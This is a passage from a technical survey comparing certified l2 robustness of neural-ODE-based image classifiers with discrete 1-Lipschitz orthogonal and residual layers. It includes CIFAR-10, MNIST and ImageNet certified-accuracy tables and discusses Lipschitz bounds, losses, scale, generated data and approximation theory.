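| Dataset and radius | Model | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
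|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Monotone equilibrium, Lipschitz bound | 95.60 | 94.42 | 83.09 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Monotone equilibrium, semialgebraic method (100 images only) | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Monotone equilibrium, Lipschitz bound | 95.60 | 93.09 | 50.56 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Monotone equilibrium, Lipschitz bound | 66.66 | 50.51 | below 7.37 |
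| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LyaNet with Lipschitz restriction | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LyaNet with adaptive sampling | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

LyaNet, an earlier method, uses Lyapunov training, which penalises states where the lead grows too slowly. FI-ODE adds the Lipschitz restriction and adaptive sampling, which concentrates training on the states where the certificate has to hold. The semialgebraic method certified 99 of 100 test images, but it needs too much computation to run on the full test set.

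*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller et al., 2023) certifies the solver's computation instead of the exact flow. An ordinary adaptive solver chooses its step size from a continuous range, so a small region of inputs can lead to infinitely many sequences of steps. The paper's solver can only keep the step size or multiply or divide it by a fixed factor, which leaves finitely many sequences. The analysis merges solver states that have the same time and step size, so the number of steps to analyse grows roughly with the square of T instead of exponentially. It then carries upper and lower bounds on every neuron through these steps to check whether the prediction can change.

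This method doesn't require the flow to contract, and it accounts for the jumps that adaptive steps can cause. Zeqiri and colleagues tested it on only two image datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, so it has no row in the CIFAR-10 comparison below.

### Orthogonal layers

*LiST* (2026) notes that certified defences have usually fixed the network's Lipschitz constant at 1. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2. Most of these networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. An orthogonal layer therefore cannot stretch a perturbation or shrink the distances between images of different classes, so it does not reduce the margin.

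The methods differ in how they keep the matrix orthogonal during training. For a skew-symmetric matrix A, the Cayley transform (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) and the matrix exponential e^A are both orthogonal. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use the exponential. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) starts from an unconstrained matrix V and computes (VVᵀ)^{−1/2}V.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

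$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top},$$

which reflects the component of the input that lies in the column space of V and leaves the rest unchanged. If V has few columns, the layer is cheap to compute. For convolutions they apply the formula separately at each spatial frequency. Their network is called BRONet.

The formula is exact apart from rounding, whereas SOC truncates an infinite series and LOT approximates a matrix square root iteratively. Lai and colleagues warn that both can produce layers that are not quite 1-Lipschitz, so some older certified scores may be slightly too high.

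*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrix directly. Each training step multiplies it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. A few terms of the exponential's power series approximate it well, and at the end of every epoch the method replaces the updated matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. This takes little enough computation to be used in networks with over a billion parameters.

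LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around borders preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly change its sign, so LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged.

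### Layers from non-expansive flows

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive discrete layers from the flow

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\nabla f(x)+Ax,$$

where f is convex and A is skew-symmetric. The gradient term never increases a distance and the rotation preserves distances, so this flow is non-expansive for any weights. The CH-NODE instead multiplies the gradient by J, so it needs damping above a threshold. Meunier and colleagues show that a field whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere must be linear, which is why their rotation term is simply Ax.

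They discretise the two terms separately. For the rotation, they use the average of the old and new states:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+A\,\frac{x_k+x_{k+1}}2.$$

Solving for the new state gives the Cayley transform of A/2, and solving the rotation exactly gives a matrix exponential, as in SOC. Both orthogonal layers are therefore time steps of a rotating flow. (The paper says that implicit Euler would increase norms here, but it shrinks them.)

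For the gradient term, they take one forward Euler step of the largest safe size. The result is the convex potential layer (CPL):

$$x\mapsto x-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^{\top}\sigma(Wx+b).$$

This is the CH-NODE with J, L and κ set to zero, K = W, and a single step whose size times γ is 2/‖W‖². With κ = 0, the flow is non-expansive but is not guaranteed to contract at a positive rate. Meunier and colleagues also tried implicit Euler for the gradient term, but training was very slow and the preliminary results were not competitive.

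One step size for the whole layer can be wasteful. If W has two orthogonal rows of lengths 1 and 10, the step is 2/100 for both units, although 2 would be safe for the unit with the short row. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL, named after semidefinite programming) give each unit its own step. In their simplest form they are

$$x\mapsto x-2W^{\top}D^{-1}\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad D_{ii}=\sum_j\big|(WW^{\top})_{ij}\big|.$$

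The entries of the diagonal matrix D are large enough that D − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, by Gershgorin's theorem. Let u be the change in Wx between two inputs and s the resulting change in σ(Wx + b). The squared distance then changes by at most

$$-4\,u^{\top}D^{-1}s+4\,s^{\top}D^{-1}s\le0,$$

because each entry of s is between 0 and 1 times the matching entry of u. Zakwan and colleagues used the same theorem in 2025 to restrict the weights of their vector field. Here it determines the step sizes, so the weights remain free.

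The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert uses a similar sum to rescale a linear map. Sandwich layers, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, place the activation between two matrices:

$$x\mapsto\sqrt2\,A^{\top}\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,Bx+b\big),\qquad AA^{\top}+BB^{\top}=I.$$

Here A is an ordinary weight matrix. The constraint applies to A and B together, so B can be larger where A is smaller. The full version also has a learned scale for each unit.

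*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compares the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of these constructions. Brau and colleagues cite it as evidence that residual terms, as in CPL and SLL, improve performance. They decline to rank the layers in their tutorial because the best choice depends on the available memory, the architecture and the target radius.

### Scores at matched radii

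Papers on discrete networks usually report certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The FI-ODE experiments use a radius of 0.141, which is 36/255, so the results in that column are directly comparable. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. It leaves out randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability.

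| Network | Status | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised neural ODE (De Marinis and colleagues) | ODE-based, 2025 | | | 76.2 | | | |
| Monotone equilibrium, Lipschitz bound | ODE-based, 2020 | | | 66.7 | below 7.4 | | |
| FI-ODE | ODE-based, 2022 | | | 78.3 | 42.3 | | |
| Cayley Large | history, 2021 | 21M | none | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
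| SOC-20 | history, 2021 | 27M | none | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT-20 | history, 2022 | 18M | none | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL XL | history, 2022 | 236M | none | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL Large | history, 2022 | 136M | none | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | history, 2023 | 236M | none | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | history, 2024 | 83M | none | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
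| BRONet-L | current, 2025 | 68M | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, width 1,024 | current, 2026 | 64M | none | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, width 2,048 | current, 2026 | 256M | none | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | current, 2025 | 68M | 4 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, width 2,048 | current, 2026 | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, width 2,896 | current, 2026 | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

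The best discrete network in the table trained without generated images reaches 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, 31 points more than FI-ODE. Even the 2021 Cayley network scores 19 points higher than FI-ODE. LipNeXt's scores appear to be the highest published for deterministic l2 certificates on CIFAR-10.

Sandwich layers have no CIFAR-10 row because the published comparisons cover them only on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 26 million parameters reached 35.3% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, close to the 36.7% reached by an SLL network nine times as large. LipNeXt reached 44.1% on CIFAR-100 at the same radius when trained without generated images and 55.2% when trained with them.

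On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A second model, trained for larger radii, has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. No ODE-based classifier appears to have a certified score on ImageNet.

FI-ODE also trails a discrete network on MNIST. The dense ReLU network that Tobler and colleagues tested with their verified certifier reached 95.40% certified accuracy at radius 0.3, three times the radius at which FI-ODE has a similar score. On CIFAR-10, however, their dense network reached only 35.95% at radius 0.141, less than FI-ODE, so a discrete architecture does not guarantee a high score.

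### Missing and loose Lipschitz bounds

Most contracting models lack Lipschitz bounds on the encoder and the head, which is the immediate obstacle to computing their certified accuracy. De Marinis and colleagues bounded the encoder, the neural ODE and the head on MNIST and FashionMNIST, so they could have reported certified accuracy on those datasets.

In the FI-ODE experiments, removing the Lipschitz constraint raises clean accuracy from 78.34% to 82.83% and accuracy under attack from 67.45% to 74.81%, but reduces certified accuracy from 42.27% to zero. The unconstrained model may be more robust, as its accuracy under attack suggests, but its Lipschitz bound is too large to certify any predictions at this radius.

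The restriction alone does not make FI-ODE match the discrete networks. FI-ODE and CPL XL have almost the same clean accuracy, but at a radius of 36/255 FI-ODE certifies 54% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 82% for CPL XL. Part of this gap may come from the certificate, which requires the lead to grow everywhere on the decision boundary, although the actual trajectories may pass near only a small part of it. FI-ODE's true robust accuracy is between 42.27% and 67.45%, a range that includes CPL XL's certified accuracy.

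Loose Lipschitz bounds noticeably reduce the certified radii of ordinary networks. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) gives an example for an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, where the global Lipschitz constant of 14.4 yields a radius of 0.028. This is 53% smaller than the radius from a bound that holds only near the image. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) finds a much larger gap between global and local values in a 110-layer residual network, where the product of the layer bounds is too loose to be useful. But it estimates the local values by gradient ascent, which can miss the steepest point, so they cannot replace the product in a certificate.

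Nobody appears to have measured this loss for a contracting neural ODE. It could be severe in a CH-NODE with strong damping, where the exact flow may shrink the margin much more than the guaranteed contraction rate shrinks the Lipschitz bound. Orthogonal layers avoid this mismatch because they preserve distances.

### The effect of the loss

In the FI-ODE experiments, Lyapunov training serves the same purpose as a margin loss. On CIFAR-10, a neural ODE without it reached 16.81% certified accuracy, and LyaNet with the Lipschitz restriction reached 41.43%. Adaptive sampling then added only 0.84 points of certified accuracy, but five points of clean accuracy. None of the contraction papers uses a training loss that targets a certified radius.

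Prach and Lampert's experiments on discrete networks had already shown that the choice of offset and temperature can determine whether a network certifies anything at a large radius. Lai and colleagues multiply the Prach–Lampert loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class after subtracting the offset, and β is a positive constant. The factor approaches zero for images with a large margin, so training concentrates on images with smaller margins. On ImageNet, this raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at radius 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at radius 108/255. LiResNet already used a margin loss, which may be why the gains were modest.

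Lai and colleagues motivate their loss by arguing that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their theorem bounds the training margin loss from below by the test error minus a complexity term. They bound this term by L/τ times the average length of an image, where τ is the required margin. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30, so for L = 1 this calculation only rules out margins above about 60. Certifying a radius of 108/255 requires a margin of only 0.6, so the theorem does not explain why certification is difficult at the radii in the table.

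Some experimental evidence supports limited capacity. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it. This doesn't contradict the experiment in which Béthune and colleagues fitted random labels, because assigning the right labels is easier than assigning them with a large margin.

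### Model size and generated data

Hu and colleagues varied network width and depth separately on a 400-class subset of ImageNet. At a depth of 32 blocks, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, increasing the depth from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going from 32 to 128 blocks added only 0.6 percentage points.

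Contracting neural ODEs are much smaller than discrete Lipschitz networks. The 2025 MNIST model of Zakwan and colleagues has eight channels, and that of Guglielmi and colleagues has a 64-dimensional state. Their size probably limits the accuracy they could certify on harder datasets, but it isn't the only reason for the gap, because the LOT network reaches 64.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 18 million parameters.

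A larger model does not help at every radius. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by two points but lowered it at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall further as the model grew, while clean accuracy kept improving. They attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, so underfitting is no longer the main difficulty at this scale.

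The usual remedy is to add generated images to the training data. Adding four million images from a diffusion model raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at radius 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. LipNeXt with 256 million parameters gained 6 and 11.6 points at the same radii. These gains are larger than most differences between recent architectures, so a comparison is fair only if the networks used the same training data.

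Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Four million images are more than six doublings of the original 50,000, yet certified accuracy rises far less than this rate implies. Either generated images help much less than real ones, or the benefit of each doubling declines.

More data could probably help ODE-based classifiers too, but it does not explain why their certified accuracy is currently lower, because the discrete networks score higher even without generated images.

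### Swapping the layers

The older rows of the table differ in architecture, loss and size, so they are a poor guide to which layer is best. Lai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by placing seven kinds of convolutional layer in the same overall architecture, with the same loss and the same generated images:

| Layer | Number of layers | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
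| LOT | 2 | 59M | 85.7 | 76.4 | 65.1 | 52.2 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 85.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 53.3 |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| Penalty on the Lipschitz constant | 12 | 83M | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| BRO | 12 | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |

The certified accuracies at radius 36/255 differ by at most two points, although some networks had fewer layers because of memory limits. Most of the variation in the older results therefore seems to come from the architecture, the loss and the data.

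SLL is the most relevant layer for comparison with neural ODEs because it is an Euler step of a gradient flow, with a separate step size for each unit. Its certified accuracy is 1.5 points below that of the best layer at radius 36/255 and 1.2 points below at 108/255. A layer derived from a non-expansive flow can therefore come close to the best layers when the rest of the setup is the same. But SLL's steps are longer than those of an accurate simulation of the flow, which affects what the layer can represent.

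### Flows cannot merge trajectories

Meunier and colleagues prove a lower bound to go with the usual upper one. If the symmetric part of the Jacobian has no eigenvalue below μ(t) at time t, then

$$\|x(T)-x'(T)\|\ge\exp\!\left(\int_0^T\mu(t)\,dt\right)\|x(0)-x'(0)\|.$$

A negative μ allows distances to shrink, but for finite μ they never reach zero. Discrete layers have no such restriction. With a single ReLU unit, W = 1 and no bias, the convex potential layer is

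$$x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|,$$

which sends 1 and −1 to the same point. The exact flow only moves positive states towards zero and never past it. An Euler step of this kind is one-to-one if it is shorter than 1/‖W‖². Between that size and the limit of 2/‖W‖², it can fold the space while still never increasing a distance.

Folding a line at 0 is useful if −1 and 1 belong to one class and 0 to another. A flow on a line keeps the points in order, so with a linear head it cannot give both −1 and 1 a higher score than 0. In two dimensions it can, because the flow can rotate the two halves of the line upwards about 0. At an angle of θ, a point x has moved to (x cos θ, |x| sin θ), and no distance between points on the line has grown. At 80 degrees the height is 0.985|x|, compared with |x| for a complete fold. A flow cannot merge distinct points, but the halves would merge only at 90 degrees, so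 this restriction has very little effect here.

No experiment isolates the effect of this restriction in an image classifier, but FI-ODE offers indirect evidence that it is not the main cause of the low scores. In FI-ODE, the vector field depends on the image, so the trajectories of different images can cross and even merge in the state space. The model's certified accuracy is still far below that of the discrete networks.

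A direct test would replace each SLL layer in the setup of Lai and colleagues with several steps, each short enough to be one-to-one, and keep the loss, the data and the number of parameters fixed. A second version could add a guaranteed contraction rate. Nobody appears to have run either experiment.

### What non-expansive layers can approximate

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that residual networks built from Euler steps of gradient flows with ReLU activations can approximate every scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set. Plain ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights cannot represent even the absolute value function without reducing its slope, whereas one of these residual layers represents it exactly, up to sign.

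The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem for Lipschitz functions. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if it meets two conditions. It must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Also, for any two points x and y and any two values that differ by at most ‖x − y‖, some member must take those values at those points. Murari and colleagues construct networks that compute one function, store its value while computing another, and then combine the two. In one version, a state with only three more coordinates than the input is enough if there are suitable linear maps between the residual layers.

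The theorem covers only networks with a single output, and Brau and colleagues note that the general case of several outputs is open. A single output is enough to classify between two classes, where the signed distance to the decision boundary can serve as the score.

Training a separate scalar network for each class extends this to more classes. Let each class's score be the signed distance to the boundary of its region, positive inside and negative outside. For an image at distance d from the edge of its own region, the correct class's score is d and every other score is at most −d, so the gap is at least 2d. The gap between two such scores has Lipschitz constant at most 2, so the certified radius is d, the exact distance to the boundary. Networks restricted to scalar outputs can therefore handle more classes in principle, although separate networks cannot share features and would require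 a lot of computation.

The theorem shows that for discrete gradient steps, non-expansiveness by itself need not limit accuracy. It does not extend to exact flows, because the Euler steps in the proof can fold the space. It also does not guarantee that a network of practical size is large enough or that training will find the right weights.
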